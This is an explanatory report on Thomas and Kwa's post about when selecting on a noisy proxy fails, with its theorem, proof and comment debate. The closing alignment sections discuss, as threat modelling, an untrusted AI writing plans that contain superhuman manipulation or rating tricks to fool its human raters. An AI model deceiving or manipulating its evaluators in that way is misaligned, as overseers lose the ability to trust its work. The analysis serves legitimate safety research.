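# Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa's "When is Goodhart catastrophic?"

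## The question the post asks and the simple model it corrects

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* is a post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, published on 9 May 2023 on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want). Thomas and Kwa ask how hard one should select for a measurement known to be flawed. They answer that if the flaw is a random error unrelated to the thing one wants, harder selection keeps giving better results as long as very large errors are rare enough. If such errors are too common, extremely hard selection does no better on average than picking at random.

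### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, repeats the common example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. Paying by the line makes the line count an even worse guide to productivity than before.

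Several different things can go wrong under that one name. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated four of them in a LessWrong post of December 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, worked them out further:

- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than its design allows for.
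- **Causal:** somebody acts on the measure directly and so cuts its link to the goal, as a teacher does by altering grades.
- **Adversarial:** another party with different aims exploits the measure, like the people in colonial India who (the story goes) bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Thomas and Kwa model only regressional Goodhart, which needs noise but no opponent or strange new circumstances. Most of the more dramatic Goodhart stories involve other kinds. For example, Arbital's AI that learns to maximize smiles and ends up producing tiny molecular smiley faces is a case of extremal Goodhart.

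### Selecting on value plus error

Suppose a firm hires on a written test. Each applicant has a true value V, the amount of good they would do the firm, which nobody can observe. The test produces a proxy score U, which equals the true value plus an error X: lucky questions, a bad night's sleep, a generous marker. In symbols,

U = V + X.

The firm draws applicants from the pool and keeps only those whose score is at least some threshold t. Thomas and Kwa use this procedure, known as conditioning, as their model of optimization in general, with a higher threshold representing more optimization. They ask what happens to E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value among the applicants who pass, as t keeps rising. They also assume that V and X are independent, so an applicant's ability gives no information about the error in their score. Readers soon criticized this assumption.

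The firm is certain to be somewhat disappointed. People who clear a high bar do so partly because they are good and partly because they were lucky, so their scores overstate how good they are. The firm can accept this if it just wants the best people available and doesn't mind overestimating them. It has a real problem only if raising the bar stops getting it better people.

### The reassuring case

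Thomas at first took Goodhart's law to mean that optimizing any imperfectly correlated proxy hard enough will fail to achieve the goal. Thomas then met an objection that, unlike most discussion of the law, was mathematical. Thomas credits Eric Neyman, a theoretical computer scientist, with first making the objection clear.

The objection starts from the simplest model of two related measurements. Let V and U be jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does every weighted sum of the two. Give both an average of zero and let them be positively correlated. Then

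E[V | U = t] = t · Cov(U,V) / Var(U).

Here Var(U) is the variance of the score, its average squared distance from the mean, and Cov(U,V) is the covariance, which measures how much score and value move together. If c is the ratio Cov(U,V)/Var(U), then V − cU has zero covariance with U, and for jointly normal quantities zero covariance implies independence. Learning that U = t therefore leaves the average of V − cU at zero, so the average of V is ct, a straight line with an upward slope.

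For example, suppose V and X are independent, with variances 1 and 4, so that the typical error is twice as large as the typical difference between applicants. The covariance of score and value is then 1, because the error contributes nothing to it. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 = 5, so the slope is 1/5. An applicant who scores 10 has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 8.

An expected true value of 2 is low for such a rare score. Only about one applicant in 260,000 scores 10 or more, while about one in 44 has a true value of at least 2, so a firm that could see V directly would find such a person far more easily. If the firm keeps everyone who scores at least 10, rather than only those at exactly 10, their average true value is still only about 2.1. But the expected true value keeps rising with the score, to 4 at a score of 20 and 6 at a score of 30. As *When is Goodhart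 catastrophic?* puts it, the proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed."

The formula can be shown on a plot of true value (vertical) against score (horizontal), where the lines of equal probability are ellipses tilted upward to the right. The correct prediction of value is the line through the points where each ellipse reaches its highest and lowest score. This line is flatter than the ellipses' long axis, which people tend to follow by eye. Using the long axis makes them too optimistic about high scorers, though it doesn't change which candidates they would predict to be best.

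### What earlier writers made of it

The same ellipse appears in *Why the tails come apart* (2014), an older, widely read essay that Gregory Lewis posted on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus. Lewis asked why the people who are most extreme on a predictor are so rarely the most extreme on the outcome. For example, the tallest men aren't the best basketball players, and the players with the fastest serves aren't the best tennis players.

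Lewis's toy model makes wealth the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normally distributed and equally important. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 will be three above. With only ten people in the first group, none is likely to be exceptionally conscientious as well. But a few of the 500 are probably two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which makes them richer than a typical member of the ten. So the richest person is probably not one of the smartest, even though intelligence never reduces wealth.

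Thomas and Kwa call this a "weak Goodhart" effect. It costs the selector the very best outcome and leaves a good one. The practical advice in *Why the tails come apart* is accordingly mild: be less confident, but keep betting on the top estimate, just as one should bet on a man of 6'11" over a man of 6'4" at basketball. (The essay does contain a slip. It puts the expected outcome at two standard deviations for someone four up on a predictor that explains half the variance. A reader commenting on *How much do you believe your results?*, a later post by Neyman, pointed out that the right multiplier is the correlation itself, the square root of one half, which gives about 2.8.)

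People who worried about AI found this mild result awkward. Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the tendency of a powerful optimizer, working on a proxy U for true values V, to seek out the places where U overstates V. One ingredient is the optimizer's curse from decision analysis, which Arbital illustrates with ten actions. Five are each worth $10, with estimates that are off by about $2. The other five are each worth −$20, with estimates that are off by about $100. The highest estimate will typically be near $12 among the good actions and near $96 among the bad ones, so anyone who trusts the estimates will usually choose an action that loses $20.

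In that example the noise is far larger for some options than for others. When every option's error comes from the same normal distribution, the curse does little harm. The Arbital entry credits Garrabrant with the observation that, under a joint normal distribution, picking the highest proxy score remains the best strategy and probably gets a very high true value too. The entry concludes that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way," wording that remains in the copy of *Goodhart's Curse* that LessWrong now hosts. *Constructing Goodhart*, another LessWrong post prompted by a question of Garrabrant's, reports the same difficulty. Although Goodhart's law seems to operate everywhere, it was "surprisingly non-trivial" to build a model in which optimizing a nearly right objective does worse than not optimizing at all, and adding random noise to the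 objective mostly failed to produce one.

### Why the normal distribution is a special case

Thomas came to think the reassuring story "a little too rosy" because it assumes normal distributions. The tail of a quantity is the probability that it exceeds a large number x, as a function of x. All tails shrink towards zero, but at very different speeds, and the normal's shrinks unusually fast. The table shows how likely a quantity is to reach at least x + 1, given that it has reached x, for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution whose tail is e^(−x), and a power law whose tail is 1/x².

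| Already at least | Normal: chance of one more unit | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 25% |
| 2 | 6% | 37% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 37% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.0025% | 37% | 83% |

Under a normal distribution, the chance that a quantity will reach the next step falls with each step it has already reached. Under an exponential distribution, the chance stays the same. Under a power law it rises, so a quantity that has reached 10 will more likely than not reach 11. Human height is roughly normally distributed, and nobody is three times as tall as the average. Wealth is much closer to a power law.

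A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that it eventually far exceeds e^(−λx) for any positive rate λ, however small. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and so is the log-normal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal. All other distributions are light-tailed, including the normal, the exponential, and any distribution with a fixed maximum. However, Thomas and Kwa's reassuring result about light-tailed errors requires a tail thinner than exponential.

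Thin tails explain why selection on the noisy test kept working. In the example above, the probability density of a pair (v, x) is proportional to e^(−(v²/2 + x²/8)), so a pair is likelier when v²/2 + x²/8 is smaller. For an applicant who scores 10 by luck alone, with v = 0 and x = 10, this sum is 12.5. For one who scores 10 by ability alone, it is 50. The sum is smallest at v = 2 and x = 8, where it is 10, which makes that combination about twelve times as likely as luck alone. Because the sum grows with the square of each part, an extreme value of either one makes it large, and the likeliest high scorer has some of both. As the threshold rises, the likeliest combination scales up with it, including the ability part. This result depends on the squares in the formula, which a noisy measurement doesn't necessarily have.

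Neyman, whose observation had supplied the reassurance, also published an example in which it fails. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023), posted on 6 May, three days before Thomas and Kwa's post, describes a government official who runs randomized trials on two thousand health interventions. The quality of the interventions is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If the noise in each trial also has standard deviation 1, the official should expect the true effect to be half the measured effect, so a measured effect of 4 suggests a true effect of 2. If the noise has standard deviation 3, the official should expect a tenth of the measured effect. Both cases follow the straight-line formula, with slopes of 1/2 and 1/10.

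In section IV the official knows only that half of the trials were noisy, not which ones. A high result is now evidence that the intervention may be good, but also that the trial was probably noisy. The chance that the trial was precise is about 50% at a result of 2 and about 8% at a result of 4. The official's distrust grows fast enough that expected quality, by Neyman's formula, falls from about 0.64 at a result of 2.5 to about 0.52 at 4.5. Beyond that it rises again, because the official is by then sure that the trial was noisy and can again estimate quality as a tenth of the result.

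In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman then makes the uncertainty more realistic by letting the noise level of each trial vary according to a log-normal distribution. Expected quality now peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and keeps falling as results get higher. That peak is roughly the 72nd percentile of quality, so no result, however high, could persuade the official that an intervention belongs in the top quarter.

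The two versions differ because their noise has different tails. Far out, half-and-half noise still has the normal tail of its noisier component, so the straight line eventually returns. Noise whose size is log-normal has a heavy tail, so an enormous result is always better explained by an enormous error. Neyman closed by asking, among other things, what would happen if quality and noise both had fatter tails than these. Thomas and Kwa wrote their post independently but describe it as something of a sequel to Neyman's. They address nearly the same question, asking which combinations of tails let selection keep working and which make it fail.

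## When selection stops producing value: the examples, the theorem and its proof

Thomas and Kwa show the effect of the tails by plotting X against V for only the pairs whose sum exceeds a threshold. The plots are easier to understand through the densities of the two variables. Suppose X and V are independent, with densities proportional to e^(−g(x)) and e^(−h(v)). Their joint density is then proportional to e^(−(g(x) + h(v))), so the most likely way to reach a given high total is the pair that minimizes g(x) + h(v).

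### Why the shape of the tail matters

If X and V are both normal, each further unit of either one lowers its probability density by a larger factor than the unit before, so the most likely high scorers on the noisy test had some ability and some luck.

Now let both densities be proportional to e^(−√|x|). Each further unit away from zero reduces the density by a smaller factor than the one before. For a total of 100, the joint density is proportional to about e^(−14.1) if X and V contribute 50 each, and to e^(−10) if one of them contributes everything, so the second case is about 63 times as likely. In the post's plot for this case, the probable outcomes are at the two ends of the threshold line, where the score is almost all X or almost all V, with equal probability.

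For tails that shrink like e^(−x^c), the switch between these patterns comes at c = 1, where every way of dividing the total is equally likely. Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, proved a precise version for two independent, non-negative quantities with the same distribution, given that they add up to exactly d. As d grows, the share contributed by either one approaches a half if c is above 1. If c is below 1, the share approaches 0 or 1 with equal chance, and at c = 1 it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The all-or-nothing pattern doesn't require heavy tails. Lehtomaa also found it in a light-tailed distribution with density proportional to e^(−x−√x), because the pattern depends on whether each further unit reduces the density by a larger or smaller factor than the one before.

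Probabilists have known for decades that when a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is large. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations of their Sum*, trace this observation to Heyde and Nagaev. They add that, once the sum exceeds a large value, the largest quantity is nearly independent of the smallest ones. So if an applicant passed the firm's written test because of one enormous error, the firm learns almost nothing about the applicant from the result.

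Even odds would still be tolerable, since half of the people who passed would be superb, but the odds needn't be even. Thomas and Kwa keep the same shape of density and make V half as spread out as X, so that its 99th percentile is half as large. The exponent in the density is now −14.1 for a value of 100 and still −10 for an error of 100. At 10,000 the exponents are −141 and −100, so an error that large is about e^41 times as likely as a value that large. At high thresholds, almost everyone who passes does so by luck.

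### The post's main example

In the example that Thomas and Kwa animate, the error X has density e^(−2√|x|), and the true value V has tails like e^(−v^0.8), smoothed near zero. Both are heavy-tailed and symmetric around zero, so an unselected applicant has an expected value of 0. X has the heavier tail. An error near 10 is about three times as likely as a true value near 10, and near 100 the ratio is about a billion.

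The animation shows the distribution of V among those who pass as the threshold rises from −5 to 150. The distribution has a broad hump around zero, from people who passed because of a large error, and a spike near the threshold, from people who passed because their V was high. As the threshold rises, the spike moves right and shrinks. For a while the movement matters more than the shrinking, so the expected value of V rises before falling again.

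The post shows the curve without giving numbers. Numerical integration of the two densities, done for this report, puts the peak expected value at about 2.8, at a threshold of 7 or 8. Expected value is still 2.7 at a threshold of 10, but falls to 1.5 at 20 and 0.3 at 150. So a firm with this test would do best with a fairly modest threshold, and most of the loss in expected value from setting it too high comes soon after the peak.

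### The theorem

Thomas and Kwa published the proof six days after the post, in a technical appendix called *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. Their main result needs X and V to be independent, and three further conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential: if X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X, then P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
- V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor: for some p greater than 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

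Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. In the limit, the applicants who pass are on average no better than applicants as a whole.

The factor of 2 in the definition of subexponential comes from the same all-or-nothing pattern. A large sum of two draws almost always comes from one large draw, and there are two chances of getting one. Power laws and log-normals are subexponential, as are tails like e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restates the theorem under the same conditions.

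Independence also sets a floor. Fix the error at any number x. The applicant then passes if V is at least t − x, and imposing a minimum on V can only raise its average. This holds for every x, so selection never does worse than picking at random, whatever the tails. (Without independence it can do far worse.)

Heavy-tailed errors alone aren't quite enough for the theorem, as an exercise in the appendix shows. Let V be standard normal, and let the error X take the value 2^n with probability 2/3^n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The tail of X shrinks roughly like a power law, but in jumps. Thomas and Kwa ask what goes wrong. By this report's calculation, the expected value of V among those selected keeps swinging between about 0 and about 0.44 as the threshold t increases. It is about 0 when t lies midway between two large powers of 2, because the error then has to be at least the higher power and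 V hardly matters. It is about 0.44 when t is just above a large power of 2, because an applicant whose error equals that power still needs a slightly positive V to pass.

### The proof in four regions

The proof starts by writing the conditional expectation as a reweighted average. An applicant of true value v passes if the error exceeds t − v. Compared with an applicant of value 0, their chance of passing is larger or smaller by the factor

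Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

The average value of those who pass is the average of V·Q(V) divided by the average of Q(V). If Q were 1 everywhere, selection would leave the average value unchanged. So Thomas and Kwa need to show that the effect of Q's departures from 1 on this ratio goes to zero as t grows.

Thomas and Kwa divide the possible values of V into four regions, using a function h(t) that grows without limit but very slowly. In their illustration, t = 25 and h(t) = 4, so the boundaries are at −4, 4 and 21.

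**Far below zero (v below −h(t))**, Q lies between 0 and 1, so selection can only remove people. Since V has a finite mean, this region's contribution to the average would shrink to zero as −h(t) moves left, even without selection.

**The ordinary range (between −h(t) and h(t)).** Nearly all applicants have values in this range. The tail of X is so flat that moving the threshold by a few units hardly changes the chance of passing it, and Q is close to 1 throughout. With the error from the main example, an applicant of value 5 is 62% more likely to pass than one of value 0 when the threshold is 100, but only 5% more likely when it is 10,000. With a standard normal error and a threshold of only 10, the same 5 units would raise the chance by a factor of more than 10^16. h grows slowly so that this range stays narrow enough for the tail to be flat across it.

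**The middle (between h(t) and t − h(t)).** An applicant in this region needs both a fairly large value and a fairly large error to pass. That combination is rare when errors are subexponential. Thomas and Kwa adapt a lemma from Foss, Korshunov and Zachary's textbook on heavy-tailed distributions to show that its probability, relative to P(X > t), shrinks faster than 1/t. Nobody in the region has a value above t, so their total contribution to the average tends to zero.

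Applicants in the top range, above t − h(t), are good enough to pass with almost no help from the error. They are few, but each adds about t to the total, so their number relative to the lucky applicants must shrink faster than t grows. The condition with p greater than 1 guarantees this, and no other part of the proof needs its full strength.

That leaves only the ordinary range, where the weights are all near 1. The average weight also tends to 1, by a similar but easier argument, so the conditional mean of V tends to its unconditional mean.

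If V has a sufficiently heavier tail than X, the two can exchange places in the theorem. The expected error then returns to its unselected level and selection raises only the true value, so even a heavy-tailed error is harmless.

### The converse

The appendix also has a positive result, which generalizes one that Gao and colleagues proved in 2022 for normal and bounded errors. Suppose X and V are independent and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, so that an error above t becomes arbitrarily unlikely to exceed t + 1. Then for any V with a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V | X + V ≥ t] grows without limit.

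The proof compares applicants below any level c, however high, with those above c + 1. An applicant below c needs an error of more than t − c to pass, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for anyone above c + 1. When t is large, an error that reaches t − c − 1 is very unlikely to reach t − c. For example, if the error is standard normal and t − c − 1 = 10, an error that has reached 10 has a 0.0025% chance of reaching 11. Even if only one applicant in a thousand is above c + 1, those applicants outnumber the ones below c by at least 40 to 1 among those who pass. As t rises further, the ratio of passing applicants below c to those above c + 1 goes to zero.

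A handful of terrible applicants can't drag down the average, because selection also favours higher values within the group below c, so that group's average never falls below what it was before selection. The overall average therefore eventually reaches c. Since c was arbitrary, the average grows without bound.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is. It would still hold if V's tail were so thin that expected value rose imperceptibly.

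### Exponential errors fall between the two results

The exponential distribution is light-tailed by the usual definition, but neither the theorem nor its converse covers it. Its ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) is the same at every t, so it isn't subexponential and doesn't meet the condition of the converse. The two results therefore leave open whether the exponential distribution fits the summary at the top of the post, "if it's light-tailed you can go full speed ahead."

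In an example worked for this report, the error X is exponential with rate 1, so that P(X > x) = e^(−x), and the value V is standard normal. An applicant whose value v is below the threshold t passes with probability e^(−(t − v)) = e^(−t)e^v. Raising t cuts all these applicants' chances by the same factor, so the mix of those who pass stays the same, except for the very few whose value alone exceeds the threshold. The mix is the normal density reweighted by e^v, which is a normal density with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of those who pass is 0.34 at a threshold of 0, 0.89 at 2 and 0.999 at 4, and it never exceeds 1.

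So selection yields only a finite gain. Extra selection does no harm here, but "light-tailed" in the post's summary has to mean lighter than exponential, as in the post's more careful statement later on. With exponential errors, the outcome also depends on V. If V, like X, is exponential with rate 1, each makes up half the total on average, and expected value rises without limit as selection increases.

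El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same plateau for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error of rate 1, their formula gives a ceiling of 0.58, compared with 0.5 without selection. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because past some point the measure and the goal are uncorrelated among the top scorers. They call it strong when that correlation turns negative, and prove this can happen when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In their setting, too, the result can't fall below random choice because the error is independent of the goal, so overselection is harmful only compared with gentler selection.

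Thomas and Kwa also offer a rough rule for when selection could start to do harm. If the measure and the goal have correlation ρ over the whole population, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). At a correlation of 0.99 that fraction is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These numbers apply to badly behaved errors; with normally distributed errors, the measure remains useful at far smaller fractions.

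### Why V's tail must be lighter by more than a linear factor

The oddest condition in the theorem is the one with t^p, which requires more than X having a heavier tail than V. Power laws show why a heavier tail isn't enough. In the table, which was worked out for this report, X and V are always at least 1, the error X has the tail P(X > t) = t^(−2), and only the tail of V changes.

| P(V > t) | Expected V, no selection | Threshold 100 | Threshold 10,000 |
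|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−2.5) | 1.67 | 17 | 167 |
| t^(−3) | 1.50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| t^(−4) | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 |

In the top row, X has the heavier tail, and luck dominates more as the threshold t rises. V is the large component in only about 9% of the cases that pass a threshold of 100, and in about 1% at 10,000. Expected value still grows, roughly as the square root of t, because the rare applicants who pass on merit have values of at least about t. At a threshold of 10,000, a 1% chance of a value above 10,000 alone adds more than 100 to the expected value.

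With a tail of t^(−4), high merit becomes rare much faster than its size increases, and the average drops back to where it started. The t^(−3) row is the boundary, where the two effects cancel and selection leaves expected value permanently at double its original level.

This is a reason not to read too much into "catastrophic". A firm in the top row would hire almost only ordinary people, but it would still be right to raise its hiring threshold if it cared about the average value of its hires and could wait for an exceptional one.

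### An older result from Bayesian statistics

In the appendix, Thomas and Kwa remark that they hadn't seen their results elsewhere, although many similar ones are in the textbook they used. Statisticians had already proved something very close for a different purpose.

They start from a prior distribution for an unknown quantity (V) and one observation of it, which equals the quantity plus an error (U). If the prior and the error are both normal, the estimate keeps moving with the observation, however extreme the observation is. According to Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling*, de Finetti first observed this behaviour in 1961, and Lindley suggested in 1968 that heavy-tailed distributions would make the estimate more robust. Dawid then found conditions in 1973 under which an observation far enough from everything else does not affect the estimate. Andrade and Omey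 (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, credit Dawid and a 1979 paper by O'Hagan with such conditions, and extend the idea to subexponential errors. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of this work. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) treats the case of fitting a line to data.

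These statisticians want this effect. They assume heavy-tailed errors so that a misplaced decimal point can't ruin an estimate. But someone who selects the highest scores is collecting exactly the observations that a sensible estimate would leave out.

The nearest forerunner of Thomas and Kwa's theorem is probably in Desgagné and Angers's *Conflicting information and location parameter inference* (2007). They describe how an observation's influence usually increases as it moves away from the other information, up to a point, and then declines to zero, as in the post's main example. They prove that the whole distribution of the unknown quantity returns to the prior as the observation goes to infinity if the error's density has a sufficiently heavy and regular tail and the prior's density becomes negligible beside it. For the mean to return as well, the prior density must still be negligible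 after one multiplies it by the quantity itself.

For power laws, this extra factor gives exactly the boundary in the table. It also explains the table's top row, where the distribution of V among those who pass converges to the original distribution while its mean goes to infinity. Desgagné and Angers condition on an exact observation rather than on a threshold, but this makes little difference in the limit, because the result for all scores above t is an average of the results for exact scores above t. Thomas and Kwa's version assumes less about the error X, which needs only a subexponential tail and not a density.

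## What the authors concluded for AI alignment, and the objections

Some researchers hope to have an AI that nobody yet trusts write alignment research, which people would then rate, acting only on what they rate highly. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses a simple model of this approach, which draws documents of 10,000 bits at random and keeps only those with a high human rating. The true value V is how much good the plan in the document would do for the future. The proxy score U is the rating, and the error X is how much the rater overrates or underrates the plan.

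### Rating plans written by an AI

This scheme is useful if judging a plan is much easier than writing a good one. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, expect judging to be easier. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is much more doubtful, and the post describes this question as a crux between him and the other two. Optimists can point to mathematics and physics, where people recognize a good formulation far more readily than they find one. But alignment may be closer to philosophy, where people often can't agree on which formulation is good.

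The theorem suggests that the two sides should also argue about the size of the rater's worst mistakes. A rater who is nearly always right can still be useless for very hard selection if the rare mistakes are large enough. If V and X are independent and selection can be arbitrarily strong, Thomas and Kwa say that getting a plan better than a random one requires the following:

- When V has a light tail, the tail of X has to be light as well.
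- When V has a heavy tail, X can have one too, but not a much heavier one.

Nobody knows which kind of tail the quality of alignment plans has, so the authors recommend making the error X light-tailed, which is safe either way. To the extent that the model is accurate, they say, a large part of alignment reduces to finding a system that classifies plans with light-tailed errors. This classifier would have to handle an exceptionally complicated subject without being dangerous itself. It would also be hard to verify, since checking a thousand ratings reveals little about an error that occurs once in a billion.

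Thomas and Kwa say that anyone whose alignment plan relies on generating and evaluating proposals should have a reason to believe that the errors are light-tailed, a reason why training an AI on feedback differs importantly from conditioning on high feedback scores, or an explanation of why dependence between V and X helps. They also warn against assuming a normal distribution by default, because its tails are much lighter than those of most real quantities.

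The post's opening summary recommends selecting less hard when errors are heavy-tailed, although the list omits this option. But finding the best threshold requires knowing the tails, and modest selection can't produce the exceptional plan that the scheme may need.

One commenter thought the advice was almost empty. As they quoted it, the advice was to have either light-tailed errors or an explanation of why inductive bias or dependence helps. They thought the model's assumptions were so poor that only the second option was left, which amounts to saying that one needs a reason to expect success.

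### Is training like conditioning?

Conditioning samples finished documents and discards most of them, whereas training an AI usually means changing its internal parameters in many small steps, each of which slightly raises the score. This method, called stochastic gradient descent, favours some solutions over others that would score just as well. Researchers call such tendencies inductive biases, and Thomas and Kwa concede that there are too many to list. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than picking the best of several samples does for the same amount of optimization.

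A commenter thought training and conditioning were generally not the same, and objected to putting the burden of proof on people who think they differ.

Kwa replied that the biases would have to favour V over X, and that somebody would have to engineer this if the training signal contained only their sum. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, gains and overoptimization came at the same relative rate under reinforcement learning as under conditioning, so Kwa's null hypothesis was that training does about as well as conditioning. Kwa thought the problem also remained under shard theory, a view that training builds an agent out of many separate learned drives, and asked why the AI would value an accurate alignment plan over a misleading one when it came to write one.

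Kwa's first argument is a reason not to count on training to do better than conditioning. It is not a reason to expect training to do equally well, since an accidental bias could just as easily favour X. The reply depends on the experiments to support that second claim.

Another reader described how pressure to score highly could change what gets written. If people mark research down for being machine-written, and the machine can't hide its origin, a machine-written paper that is good by ordinary standards won't get a high rating. One that does must have something unusual that offsets the penalty, and the usual relation between rating and quality may not hold for such papers. The reader compared this to causal Goodhart. Someone replied that it was extremal Goodhart instead, because very high scores by themselves bring a shift in the kind of paper. The reader answered that the effect doesn't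 require a very high score.

In a longer critique in the comments, one commenter proposed a more realistic optimizer, which first learns an approximation to U and then maximizes that approximation. The gap between the approximation and U would be a second source of error, which Thomas and Kwa's model doesn't include. The commenter also noted that Thomas and Kwa never say what the distribution of options represents, and guessed that it might be a preference for simple solutions.

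### Averaging many ratings

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested removing heavy-tailed errors by averaging many independent evaluations, because the central limit theorem makes averages approximately normal.

Averaging the scores of many raters only partly solves the problem of heavy-tailed error. Suppose the chance of an error above x is x^(−3) when x is large. When the average of 100 independent errors exceeds a large x, the cause is usually a single rater whose error exceeds 100x. Any of the 100 raters could make that error, so the chance is about 100 · (100x)^(−3), which is x^(−3)/10,000. Averaging makes large errors 10,000 times rarer, but the tail keeps its shape. The central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution, and with a fixed number of raters the far tail stays heavy. Selection therefore stays useful up to a higher threshold and then fails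 as before.

The median would do better. For the median of 101 ratings to be too high by more than x, at least 51 raters must overrate the plan by more than x, so the tail is still a power law but an extremely steep one, shrinking roughly like x^(−153).

Both calculations require the raters to err independently. The commenter who proposed averaging doubted that they would, since people who separately rate the same thing tend to share weaknesses. A plan written persuasively enough to fool one expert will probably fool many others, and neither an average nor a median removes an error that they all make.

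### Is the error independent of quality?

Thomas and Kwa don't believe that V and X are independent in practice. They expect more complicated or more heavily optimized plans to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate. V and X would then both be more variable for the same plans. In some cases dependence could help. For example, a formal proof may be excellent work and also easy to check.

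The commenter leogao thought that dependence was a much more likely cause of catastrophic failure than independent, heavy-tailed noise. The longer critique explained why with what amounts to extremal Goodhart. An expert who reads an ordinary alignment proposal will judge its quality well, but if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's opinion will no longer reflect its quality at all. The commenter didn't expect the result to look anything like independent random noise.

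The reader who had called the advice almost empty asked when the assumptions would ever hold. They could think of one setting, a complex system under small disturbances, where small effects add up approximately linearly and a careful analyst can account for everything except an unrelated residue. But strong optimization means large disturbances, so this setting doesn't apply.

Kwa replied by suggesting where V and X come from. Some features of a plan both improve it and raise its rating, such as a solution to the shutdown problem (how to ensure that an AI lets people switch it off). Others raise the rating without improving the plan, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone. The features that produce enormous errors would be things like extreme persuasiveness, or a trick that gets the rater to enter a huge number. Kwa saw no reason for these to have a large effect on quality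 too.

The reader asked whether the argument was circular, in that the paper assumed independence because it produces Goodhart's law. Kwa denied this, but admitted that he and Drake Thomas had chosen independence partly because it made the proof easier, and that the proof had still been "a huge pain." He was also less confident in the other half of the argument, that features which make a plan extremely good have little effect on the rating error, and he expected that a weaker assumption would have to replace independence.

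Kwa's picture is plausible for a persuasive tone but less so for a plan written by an AI with aims of its own, because such an AI has most reason to be persuasive when its plan is bad for the people rating it. The trick with the rating box also requires a scale without an upper limit. If ratings stop at 10 and quality doesn't, the rating must understate a plan more the further its quality exceeds 10, so the error can't be independent of quality. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge a related worry that the world may contain only pairs of ratings and qualities, and that the error X may be an artificial quantity obtained by subtracting one from the other. They consider the split fairly natural but don't argue for it in the post.

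### How a fair rater can select terrible plans

If a rater's errors are independent of the plans' true quality, selecting plans by their ratings never does worse on average than picking at random. Showing this is the post's first exercise. The second is to find a case where the errors depend on quality and selection does worse on average than random, even though the rater is unbiased, meaning that the average error is zero for plans of every quality.

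The solution in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives V the density ½e^(−|v|), which is symmetric around zero. The rater scores every plan with v ≥ 0 exactly right. For a plan with negative v, the error is +(v² − v) or −(v² − v) with equal probability. A plan worth −10 therefore scores either 100 or −120, and the average is the correct −10.

A plan can reach a positive threshold t in two ways. It can have a value of at least t, which has probability ½e^(−t). Or it can have a value of −√t or below and a lucky toss, which has probability ¼e^(−√t). The second probability shrinks far more slowly, so terrible plans soon dominate, as these values worked out from the two formulas show:

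| Threshold | Share of passing plans with negative value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 79% | −1.3 |
| 9 | 99.5% | −3.9 |
| 25 | almost 100% | −6.0 |
| 100 | almost 100% | −11 |

Mild selection raises expected value slightly, but stronger selection makes it fall roughly as −√t, without limit. The authors note that the same strategy works for any V with a finite mean and no lower bound, if the errors on bad plans grow fast enough.

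They then leave readers a harder exercise, which is to produce the same behaviour when the variance of the error is at most 1 for plans of any quality. One solution is to make the big overestimates rare. The score overrates a plan of negative value v by a = v² − v with probability 1/(1 + a²), and otherwise underrates it by 1/a. The average error is then 0 and the variance is 1. For plans worth −10, a is 110, so about one in 12,100 scores 100 and the rest score within 0.01 of their true value. Among plans that score at least 100, those with negative value still outnumber good ones by more than 10^34 to 1, and their average value is between −10 and −11.

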